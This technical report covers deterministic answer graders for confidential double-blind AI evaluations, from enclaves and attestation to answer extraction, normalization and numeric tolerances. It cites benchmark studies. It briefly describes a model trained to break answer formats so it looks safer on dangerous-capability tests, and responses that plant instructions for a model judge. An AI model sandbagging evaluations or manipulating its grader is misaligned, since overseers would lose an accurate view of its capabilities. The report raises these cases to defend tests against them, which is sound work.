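# Deterministic graders and answer-equivalence checking for confidential capability tests

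## What a deterministic grader does in a confidential test

In a confidential capability test, one party's secret AI model answers another party's secret questions, and the test reveals little more than a score. A deterministic grader produces that score using ordinary code that marks each answer right or wrong by fixed rules, with no language model judging. It should return the same verdict every time it runs on the same answer. The grader checks answers against an answer key, which may be a list of reference answers, a set of tests that a program must pass, or a description of the final state a computer system should reach.

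Confidential tests exist because both the developer and the evaluator have secrets to protect. A developer wants to keep its model's weights secret because anyone who copies them can run the model. An evaluator wants to keep the questions secret because a model that has trained on them can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Until recently, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluator had to hand over the prompts or the developer had to hand over the weights. Secrecy also matters in dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could do or help with severe harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because a good set of questions on such a subject can itself contain hazardous information.

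The two parties may be a company and a testing institute, two competitors, or rival states. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect certificates from hardware to be most useful where trust is low, for instance where commercial or geopolitical competitors have agreed to common AI standards. Among other things, they propose using the hardware to confirm that a developer ran a given safety evaluation. Governments have started to take part. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing across organizations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Rivals won't take each other's word for a score, so they also have to agree on the grading rules beforehand.

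### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes it as a protected slice of the processor and memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip creates a fresh encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in RAM, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A cloud company that physically inspected the memory would find only encrypted data. This protection is strong, but a cloud company and a chip manufacturer acting together could defeat it, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several published attacks on enclave hardware. The software inside also has to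 be free of leaks. A remote-login server, for example, would let an administrator log in and change the code.

Attestation is a signed report from the hardware showing which software an enclave is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the key. As the enclave boots, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, before handing over control. The chip then signs the hashes. Before uploading anything, each party checks the signature, checks that the report is fresh by having it include a random number the party chose, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The comparison is most useful when the party can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash. Otherwise the party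 knows that some fixed program is running but not what it does. Attestation also doesn't show whether the grader has bugs.

### Where the grading happened in two real systems

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Its partners were OpenMined, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 rehearsal in which OpenMined and staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran GPT-2 against a biology dataset inside an enclave. The test had five rows. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that both the model and the data were public, so neither side had anything secret to protect.

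Trask and colleagues describe the procedure behind the 2026 pilot. One party launches the enclave and pays for it, and its only special privilege is that it can switch the enclave off. Each party requests a signed hash of the enclave's software from the enclave. The developer may supply a mock model whose interface behaves like the real one, so that the evaluator can write test code against it. Each side then uploads its secret assets and code through PySyft, OpenMined's software. Either side may black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each party reviews the other's submission, and the enclave runs the code only after both approve. It then releases the result to the party or parties they chose.

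The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100, a data-center chip with enclave support, in Google's cloud. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

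Trask and colleagues report that the arrangement fell short of the design in a few places. Gemini depends on proprietary functions that the team judged too laborious to replace, so nobody could inspect or allowlist all of the code, which AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report, so the check depends on the model's developer. A friendly evaluator can accept that, but a rival state probably could not.

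The more important gap for this report is that the pilot doesn't show how to grade responses inside the enclave, which two parties who distrust each other would need to know. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the outputs, and its staff graded the responses after they had left the protected environment. The paper gives no scores. Human grading made sense because AILuminate tries to draw out harmful content, and no answer key can list every reply that would count as a violation. In its ordinary public tests, the benchmark uses a tuned ensemble of evaluation models, as MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains. If the responses go to the evaluator, the evaluator learns much more about the model than its score. The developer can't see the prompts, the responses or the grading, so it has to trust the score it receives.

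A year earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had built a research prototype that did the scoring inside the enclave. In their protocol, the auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and dataset. The auditor then loads both into the enclave in encrypted form, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The audit code runs in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and outputs one aggregated result. The enclave publishes this result to a public log, along with an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model, the code and the data. Because the grader is part of the audit code, the code's hash covers it too.

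The prototype used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, a compressed version of the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Each benchmark needed a quite different grader.

| Benchmark | Task | Grader | Result in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice exam question | Compare the letter given with the key | 51.4% correct |
| XSum | Summarize a news article | Measure similarity to a reference summary with BERT, a small language model | Mean similarity of about 0.47 |
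| ToxicChat | Reply to a user's message, which may be a jailbreak attempt | Classify the reply with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT | 2.4% of replies toxic |

Only the MMLU grader is deterministic in the sense used here. The XSum and ToxicChat graders may well return the same number on every run, but that number comes from a trained network, and a reader could not work it out from rules. The MMLU prompt told the model, in capitals, to answer with only A, B, C or D, but the code could not find a letter in some replies. Accuracy was 51% with those replies counted as wrong and 57.4% with them left out, which implies that about one reply in ten was unreadable.

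Running all this in the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as running it on an ordinary GPU, mainly because Nitro enclaves compute on CPUs. That obstacle has largely gone, as Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their H100 setup below 5%. They now regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

### From response to verdict

According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four mathematics graders, a grader "extracts a substring, normalises it, and compares it to a reference". The only other step is the verdict. A small example shows most of what can happen in this process. Suppose a question asks for the chance that two tosses of a fair coin match, and the answer key contains "0.5". After a few lines of reasoning, the model's response ends with "The answer is 1/2."

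Extraction means finding the final answer in the response. If the code searches for the words "The answer is" and takes the rest of the line, it gets "1/2." with the period attached. A common shortcut is to take the last number in the text, but the code may then get "2", and the model loses the point before the grader compares answers.

Normalization removes differences that do not matter from an answer, such as spaces, letter case or a trailing period, so "1/2." becomes "1/2". How much to normalize is a matter of judgment. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026), which describes the rule-based graders for a text-recognition model, lets the code remove differences of representation but not fill in a missing field or fix a wrong structure. A grader could go further and put every answer into a canonical form, a single standard way of writing an object, so that all fractions become decimals or all decimals become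 fractions.

The comparison step determines whether "1/2" and "0.5" count as the same answer. A character-by-character match rejects the answer because the strings differ. A numerical comparison accepts it if the code can read a fraction as a number. Python's standard conversion reads "0.5" but raises an error on "1/2". A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program, which finds that the difference between the two is zero. One of the graders that Xin tested tries an exact string match first, then a numerical comparison within a tolerance (the largest difference from the key that still counts as right), then a symbolic comparison.

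The verdict is usually 1 or 0, and the score is the average over all questions. The grader also needs a rule for answers that raise an error during conversion. *PolyOCR-Venus* gives these answers zero.

Which of these choices is correct depends on the question. If the question asked for a decimal, rejecting "1/2" would be defensible, and in a question about dates, "1/2" doesn't mean a half. Xin therefore writes a contract for each grader that states which forms of answer the grader is meant to handle, and counts a rejection as an error only if the contract covers that form of answer. This suits a confidential test well because the contract can be given to the model with the question, and both parties can sign it.

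### False negatives, false positives and coverage

A false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejects, like the "1/2" above under exact matching. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in the training and evaluation of language models, define the two rates as conditional probabilities:

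- false-negative rate = P(grader rejects | answer is correct)
- false-positive rate = P(grader accepts | answer is wrong)

The false-negative rate is calculated over correct answers and the false-positive rate over wrong ones. If a model gives 80 correct and 20 wrong answers, and the grader rejects 8 of the correct ones and accepts 1 of the wrong ones, the false-negative rate is 10% and the false-positive rate is 5%. Which answers count as correct depends on what the designer meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer based on faulty reasoning is correct if the test is about final answers, but a false positive if it is about reasoning. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case a grader with no bugs will still reject a correct answer.

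Coverage is the share of answers on which the grader returns a verdict rather than crashing or timing out. In Xin's notation it is (n_TRUE + n_FALSE) / n, where n_TRUE counts acceptances, n_FALSE counts rejections, and n counts all answers. Omitting coverage can make a bad grader look perfectly strict. A program that crashes on every wrong answer has a false-positive rate of zero because it never accepts one. Xin therefore reports "N/A" where a grader returned no verdicts. Coverage can also miss failures. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests automatically written checkers, notes that a checker that catches its own internal error and returns "fail" formally counts as having made a valid decision, even though it may not have finished the check. In a sealed test that releases only the total, a crash recorded as "fail" can't be told apart from a wrong answer.

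Errors of this kind are common. Xin found that one widely used string-based grader rejected about a quarter of correct answers when they were rewritten between fractions and decimals, such as "1/2" as "0.5".

### Code or a model judge

The alternative is a model judge, a language model that takes the response and the key and checks whether they agree. It would accept "1/2" without a special rule, but two parties who distrust each other still have reasons to prefer a deterministic grader.

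An engineer on each side can read a deterministic grader of a few hundred lines in an afternoon. Once both sides approve it, they can fix its hash and check that the enclave runs only that version. They can also hash a model judge's weights, but reading the weights doesn't show how the judge will grade a given answer. An enclave that cannot send data out cannot call a commercial service, so one party would have to supply the judge and the other would have to trust it.

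Code is also easier to rerun. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, uses rule-based grading partly because third parties can repeat and audit it without access to commercial models, whereas a judge's verdict shifts with the wording of its prompt and with random sampling. Careful record-keeping narrows the difference. For tasks graded by a judge, *PolyOCR-Venus* commits to recording the exact model version, prompt, decoding settings, retry policy and date. Code is not perfectly repeatable either. Xin had to pin the version of a parsing library because results changed between versions, and a time limit on symbolic comparison can make a verdict depend on the machine's speed.

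Judges can also be manipulated, which matters more when the party under test has a stake in the result. The response goes into the judge's prompt, so it can contain instructions to the judge. Cruder tricks also work. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. Rule-based answer checkers tend to make the opposite error, rejecting answers they should accept, though the survey found exceptions among both judges and checkers, and simple rules have loopholes too.

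By using a deterministic grader, the parties give up the ability to accept correct answers in wording that nobody foresaw. In *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, a rule-based grader accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from a small model. A model judge then reviewed the 5,981 rejected answers and accepted 1,753, many of which were rearranged equations or used a different name for the same unit or constant. If the judge was right each time, the rules had found only about 30% of the correct answers. But model judges accept answers readily, so some of those 1,753 were probably wrong and the true loss is likely smaller. Someone could read a few dozen of the disputed answers in an open benchmark, but nobody can in a sealed test, so any wording the grader has to accept must be in its rules before the enclave starts.

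## Extracting an answer and matching it exactly

Exact matching, which compares two strings, is the simplest kind of deterministic grading. But models put the same answer in different places and write it in different ways, so a score can depend heavily on which part of the response the code extracts and which differences it ignores.

### Finding the answer in a response

Most tests require the model to put its answer next to a marker that code can find. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, requires a line with "Final Answer:" followed by "True", "False" or a whole number. The parser ignores letter case and surrounding spaces but allows no other variation. In mathematics the marker is often a box, written with the typesetting command `\boxed{5}`. The marker can also be a field in JSON, a text format for structured data. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring schemes for multiple-choice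 tests, has the model return a JSON object with the fields "answer" and "explanation". A model that fills them in that order commits to an answer before explaining it.

Models sometimes leave the marker out, so many graders use a cascade of regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the text to look for. The code tries each pattern in turn and stops at the first one that matches. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe the cascade for MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question:

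1. Look for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J.
2. Look for "Answer:" followed by such a letter.
3. Take the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone anywhere in the response.
4. Pick an option at random.

Because "I" is one of the ten option letters, Rule 3 records option I if a model replies only "I cannot help with this". Models often refuse questions in dangerous-capability tests, and each such refusal would count as correct whenever the right answer is option I. Rule 4 can award a point for a question the model never answered, and the verdict can change between runs unless the parties fix the random seed.

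How often the fallback rules are needed depends on the model. Nowak and colleagues ran a similar cascade, adapted to answers written out in full, on 13 models. The first rule handled more than 95% of outputs for ten models, but only 73% and 84% for two small DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting slips such as missing spaces.

A response may also contain several candidate answers. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small models, takes the first letter it finds in the final answer. Applied to a whole response, that rule would extract A from "A common mistake is to choose B". In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found a failure of this kind when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One model wrote explanations where the benchmark expected letters, the code took the first option letter in each explanation,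 and the model scored 48 points below its peers.

Taking the last match is usually safer, since models tend to give their final answer at the end, but the rule still has to agree with the prompt's instructions. CTI-Bench prompts models to put a software vulnerability's severity code on the final line, but its grader takes the last such code anywhere in the response. Berriche and colleagues found that these two rules gave different results on 30.4% of the responses from which at least one of them extracted a code.

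Sometimes a grader extracts an answer from text that the model did not write. The SecEval benchmark limited responses to five tokens (word fragments), but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. The grader searched the error messages for answer letters and found a few correct ones, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

### When the code finds nothing

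*PetriBench* counts an unreadable response as wrong and publishes a record of every parsing failure. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves unreadable responses out of the score. This exclusion made little difference because a model judge did most of the extraction and 99.9% of responses yielded an answer.

When code alone extracts the answers, leaving out the unreadable ones can make a score meaningless. On one CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark counts only readable answers, so it gives the model 100%, whereas dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%. AthenaBench also drops unreadable answers from a similar task. When Berriche and colleagues put them back with the worst possible mark, nine of the ten models lost points, with a median loss of 55.9.

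A sealed test should count unreadable answers as wrong, since otherwise a model could raise its score by answering only the questions it was sure of. The enclave should also release the number of unreadable answers, because it is the only sign either party will get that the format went wrong, and releasing it discloses almost nothing about the questions.

### Normalizing the answer

For short text answers, *EffGen* converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces before testing for equality. If that fails, it accepts any answer within two single-character edits of the key. Each rule removes a difference that matters for some questions. Lowercasing merges Co (cobalt) with CO (carbon monoxide). Removing punctuation turns 2.5 into 25. Lowercasing and then removing articles deletes the answer "A". The edit allowance is the riskiest rule because it accepts 1914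 when the key is 1912. *EffGen* avoids some of these problems by handling letters and numbers separately.

Number formats also vary by language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. A public MGSM grader deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops trailing zeros after the point. If a French response gives two thousand as "2.000", the grader reads 2. If the response gives "2 000", the grader takes the last number and reads "000".

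Peter and colleagues wrote a new extraction function that allows for these conventions. On the same questions, GPT-5's French score rose from 80.0% to 90.0%, while its English score stayed at 97.6%. Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 86.4% in Bengali, because it often wrote Bengali numerals, which the new function converts. Much of the remaining gap between languages came from mistranslated questions. Anyone relying on the original scores would have concluded that the models were worse at mathematics in French.

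Peter and colleagues warn against reusing their function on other tasks without revising it. For instance, the function drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, which is safe only because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. It is easier to prevent formatting differences by asking in the prompt for the digits 0 to 9, a full stop for decimals and no thousands separator.

### Comparing letters, names and sets

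Even a single-letter answer can be matched by more than one rule. RedSage-Bench reports both an exact match and a prefix match, which accepts any response that begins with the right answer. One model's responses scored 0.3% on the exact match and 80.0% on the prefix match.

Names are harder to match because they have aliases. For example, APT28 and Fancy Bear are the same hacking group. CTI-Bench has a strict rule for naming attackers and a lenient one that credits aliases and related groups, while AthenaBench is strict. Berriche and colleagues found differences of up to 70 points between scores on the two benchmarks, although the benchmarks also ask different questions. Crediting related groups risks accepting wrong answers. An answer key that lists every acceptable alias avoids this, provided the people who write it know them all.

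Some questions have several correct options. The grader turns the chosen letters into a set, so that "A, C" equals "C, A", and gives a point only if the set equals the key. SecEval has 927 such questions, and some are worded as if only one option were right. Among the eight models with readable output, 10.1% to 33.0% of responses to these questions gave only one option and so scored zero. The prompt should state that more than one option may be correct.

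Requiring the whole set makes guessing much harder. With four options and one correct answer, a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 4. With five options, any of which may be correct, there are 2^5 = 32 possible sets, or 31 without the empty set, so a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 31, or about 3.2%. On 100 questions, blind guessing averages about 25 points in the four-option format, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and about 3 points in the set format, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

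Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g. Its expected score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

If the model guesses blindly when it can't work out an answer, a score of 40% implies that it can answer 20% of the questions without guessing in the four-option format and about 38% in the set format. If the model can rule out keys that don't have two or three letters, only 20 sets remain and its chance of guessing correctly rises to 1 in 20.

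Prompts can also reveal the correct answers. Nowak and colleagues wrote questions and options out of random words, so that models could only guess, and put five worked examples in the prompt. When they moved the correct answers in the examples and the questions to the same position, gpt-oss-20b averaged 95%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A sealed test should shuffle its options and either balance the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples or leave the examples out.

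The set format has a drawback too, because it gives almost no credit for partial knowledge. A model that judges each of five options correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets the whole set right only 0.8^5 = 33% of the time. Another way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for wrong answers and let the model abstain, as in one of the prompts in *Check The Scoreboard*. With four options, a penalty of a third of a point makes a blind guess worth zero on average, because 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0.

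### How many correct answers the rules miss

Errors like these once distorted a widely used public ranking. In February 2025 the AI company Hugging Face re-graded the mathematics answers of all 3,751 models on its Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the test had 1,324 hard problems, and models had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Five worked examples in the prompt showed this format.

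The old grader failed to extract many answers. It found nothing in "So it's" followed by 1/9, or in "Concluding he has" followed by a boxed 5 and "cars". When it did extract an answer, it could not parse some notation, such as intervals and matrices (see the section on equal expressions). It also compared some parsed answers incorrectly, treating 1/3 as different from 0.333333 and "k = 1" as different from "1".

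A new grader called Math-Verify credited models with solving 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in boxes. The old grader had underscored some models more than others, so the top 20 in mathematics changed substantially.

Those figures combine extraction, parsing and comparison. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to separating these steps by running three graders on identical outputs from two Qwen3 models. The prompt specified a last line beginning "Answer:", but the models had been trained to put their answers in a box and often wrote the box without that line.

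| Model and test | "Answer:" line, string match | "Answer:" line or box, string match | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, extracting the boxed answer added 59.6 points. Math-Verify added another 18.2 points, for instance by accepting 0.5 for 1/2. Math-Verify also has its own extraction rules, so part of its gain may come from extraction. On AIME, a contest where every answer is a whole number, Math-Verify added only 2.5 and 3.3 points. Asking for whole numbers therefore removes most comparison errors, but the code still has to extract the number.

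When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% with the strictest grader but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% with Math-Verify. The model had begun to write plain "Answer:" lines as instructed, and Math-Verify could not parse them when the answer was a name or a letter. The researchers then ran two extraction passes and accepted a response if either found the right answer, which recovered 3.2 points. That rule is risky when the party under test has a stake in the score, because a response with one answer in a box and another on the last line gets two chances to be marked correct.

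In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the same two kinds of loss across 36 open models and 15 tasks. They asked the models to write "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They graded multiple-choice letters by exact match, answers from a passage by word overlap, and mathematics with Math-Verify. They compared these grades with those of a large model judge, which agreed with human markers on 97.5% of 3,212 checks. The table shows how many points scores changed because of unreadable answers, and then because of failed matches.

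| Model | Multiple choice | Answers from a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 / −0.1 | −0.1 / −18.3 | −29.0 / −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.1 / +0.2 | 0.0 / −28.7 | −1.1 / −9.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −0.5 / −23.3 | 0.0 / −25.1 | −2.6 / −7.7 |

Gemma followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 29 points on passage questions. Wordy answers often caused such losses because they followed the format but did not match the key. Llama's losses in mathematics came almost entirely from answers that the code could not extract. Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking of the 36 models.

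Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a small language model to grade responses. On multiple-choice questions, it graded 97.7% of responses correctly, against 88.8% for the rules. When they used it only on responses the rules couldn't read, accuracy reached just 90.5%, so most of the rules' errors were on responses where the code had found an answer. The trained grader can run on a laptop, but it is still a model judge.

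Comparisons with human marking show the same pattern. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, an annotator marked 1,200 answers from three other models on four tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 57% under the rules and 92% from the annotator. On MMLU, the rules put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B by 80% to 79%, while the annotator put Qwen ahead by 85% to 80%. The rules never gave a model a higher total than the annotator. The model judges' scores were much closer to the annotator's overall but were sometimes too high. They gave Gemma 61% on MMLU-Pro, where both the rules and the annotator gave it 59%. Each comparison uses 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

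### When the format is part of the ability

The parties can decide whether format is part of the ability being tested by asking whether a deviation would stop the person or program that uses the answer in the real task. One stray character can break a shell command, a software patch or a message to another program, so an evaluator could rightly argue that a model which ignores a one-line formatting instruction has failed those tasks. But a person can use the name of a gene just as well if it is in bold type or in a box.

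By that standard, most of the failures above are noise. Berriche and colleagues checked their eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that none was meant to measure format compliance. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that formatting belongs in a separate test of instruction-following and that small differences such as bold type should not affect other scores.

The problem persists with better models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in solving linguistics problems, compares answers with the key by position, so one missing line can cause every later answer in a row to be marked wrong. Simple repairs, such as removing item labels, raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, and never lowered a score.

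In a dangerous-capability test, each correct answer that a strict grader rejects also makes the model look safer than it is. A developer that wants a low score could even train its model to break the format without removing the ability. The parties can guard against this by publishing the format with sample questions, letting the developer practise on them, and agreeing that the result is void if more than a small share of the answers is unreadable.

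### Enforcing a format and what it costs

The software that runs the model can also enforce an output format through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given grammar. The grader can then extract the answer by reading a field, and both parties can inspect the grammar beforehand.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models may produce a "wrong answer, valid schema", meaning an answer that fits the required format but is incorrect. Requiring the model to answer with a letter also hides refusals, because a model that would have declined must choose an option and will sometimes be right by luck. Adding "ABSTAIN" to the permitted answers lets the model decline in a way the grader can count.

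Studies disagree about how much accuracy these formats cost:

- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) blames enforcement. Merely requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models, while enforcing it cost 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.
- *The Format Tax* (2026) blames the request. Most open models it tested lost accuracy whether or not the software enforced the format, though recent closed models seem to have overcome this.
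- *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found effects in both directions on tasks such as writing out orders and invoices. Enforcement raised one weak model from 0% to 75% and lowered the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.
- *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that enforcement should do no harm when the prompt, the grammar and the grader all expect the same format, since it then removes only invalid outputs. In its experiments, constrained models did better under those conditions.

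The disagreement shrinks considerably once the reasoning is separated from the answer. *Constrained Decoding* accepts that models can do worse when they have to reason inside JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell to 10% when it had to answer through a function call and filled in the fields without reasoning first. Letting models reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Claude Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

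For multiple-choice questions, a grader can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. This measures something different, because the model doesn't write out any reasoning. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% this way and 45.7% from its written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, respectively.

A sealed test works better when it lets the model reason freely and constrains only a short final line. The software must then let the reasoning finish. RedSage-Bench originally stopped each response at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off before it had answered. Removing that stop, allowing enough tokens and stripping out the reasoning before extraction raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points.

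## Comparing numbers within a tolerance

String matching is often too strict for extracted numbers, because one correct solver may write 2.35 and another 2.3457. A numerical grader converts the answer and the key to numbers and accepts the answer if the two are close enough. The designer has to choose the tolerance, and one setting rarely suits a whole test.

### Absolute and relative tolerance

Let x be the answer and g the key. With an absolute tolerance a, x passes if |x − g| ≤ a. For example, if a = 0.01 and the key is 3.14, anything from 3.13 to 3.15 passes. With a relative tolerance r, x passes if |x − g| ≤ r·|g|, so the allowed error grows with the size of the key. If r = 0.05 and the key is 200, anything from 190 to 210 passes.

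An absolute tolerance works badly when the keys differ greatly in size. If a = 0.01, a key of 5,000,000 requires about nine correct digits, while a key of 0.004 lets an answer of 0 through. A relative tolerance adapts to size but breaks down when the key is 0. The allowed difference is then also 0, and the grader rejects a correct calculation that ends at 0.00000000000000001 because of rounding inside the computer. The usual remedy combines the two:

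|x − g| ≤ max(a, r·|g|)

The relative part sets the limit for large keys, and the absolute part sets it for keys near zero. With a = 0.001 and r = 0.05, the two parts are equal when the key is 0.02.

*PEP 485* (Barker, 2015), the proposal that added a closeness function to Python, set the default absolute tolerance to zero because no other value suits every scale. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, adds the relative and absolute tolerances instead of taking the larger, and its default absolute tolerance is 0.00000001. Its documentation warns that 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 therefore count as close, although one is twice the other.

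Python's function also multiplies r by the larger of the two numbers, whereas the rule above always uses the key. Barker recommends scaling to the known value when the question is whether a result lies within some percentage of it. Scaling to the key also matters when a test has something at stake, because Python reads the text "inf" as infinity, and if the answer sets the scale, an infinite answer has an infinite tolerance. Python's function handles infinity separately, but a grader that copied only its formula would accept "inf" for every key. A grader that rejects only answers that are too far from the key will also accept the text "nan" (not a number), because that check always comes out false for "nan". The grader should reject both before comparing anything.

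### Units, percentages and logarithmic scales

A relative tolerance makes sense only if zero means none of the quantity. For example, 20 °C and 293.15 K are the same temperature, but a 5% tolerance allows an error of 1 degree if the answer is in Celsius and 14.7 degrees if it is in kelvin.

Logarithmic scales have the same problem. Engineers write a power of one watt as 0 dBW (decibels relative to a watt) or 30 dBm (decibels relative to a milliwatt). A 5% tolerance accepts only 0 in dBW, but in dBm it accepts 28.5 to 31.5, which is 0.71 to 1.41 watts. An absolute tolerance can also mislead, because an allowance of 0.5 is an error of about 12% for a power in decibels but a factor of 3.2 for the acid concentration behind a pH value. The designer should decide what ratio is acceptable, then convert it to the scale in use. A 5% overestimate of the power or concentration is a difference of 0.21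 decibels or 0.021 pH units.

Dropping the unit is riskier still. Confusing dBW with dBm misstates a power by a factor of 1,000, as Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *WirelessBench*, a test of agents that manage mobile networks. A grader that strips units and compares the numbers would accept "30 dBW" for a key of "30 dBm" and reject "0 dBW", which is correct. In *WirelessBench*, confusions of unit or magnitude made up 23% of the recorded errors, and the grader gives such answers zero. The parties can have the grader convert units, or they can name the unit in the question and ask for a bare number. The second option leaves less code to check.

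A model may write 50% as "50", "50%" or "0.5", and a grader that strips the percent sign and accepts both 50 and 0.5 will also accept "0.5%", which is 100 times too small. A relative tolerance can also be too loose for values near 100%. If the key is a reliability of 99.9%, a 5% relative tolerance accepts 95%, which implies 50 times as many failures. It is better to ask for the failure rate.

### Rounding and floating-point error

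Most software stores numbers as binary fractions with about 16 significant digits, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which an equality test treats as different from 0.3. Longer calculations can accumulate larger errors. Barker chose a default relative tolerance of one in a billion, reasoning that a good algorithm should not lose more than about half the available digits. This tolerance is large enough to cover differences between computers and ten million times smaller than a 1% tolerance. Graders need a similar allowance when they test whether two formulas are equal by evaluating both at the same points.

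Rounding by people causes much larger differences. A key rounded to two decimal places can be 0.005 away from the true value, so the absolute tolerance must be at least 0.005, or the grader may reject an answer that is more accurate than the key. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, applies this idea in its instructions to a model judge, allowing 0.005 for an answer of 10.65 and 0.05 for an answer of 10.7. But this tolerance depends on the number of decimal places in the model's answer, so a model could widen it by rounding. An answer of "11" would get a tolerance of 0.5 and pass against a key of 10.65. A sealed test should instead base the tolerance on the number of decimal places in the key.

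Even then, the number of significant figures can be ambiguous. A key of 1,200 may have two, three or four, which implies a tolerance of 50, 5 or 0.5. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, dropped a general rule about significant figures and wrote an accepted range into each numerical key. Its grader is a model judge, but the method suits code even better, since code only has to check that the answer falls within the range.

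### Why whole numbers need exact comparison

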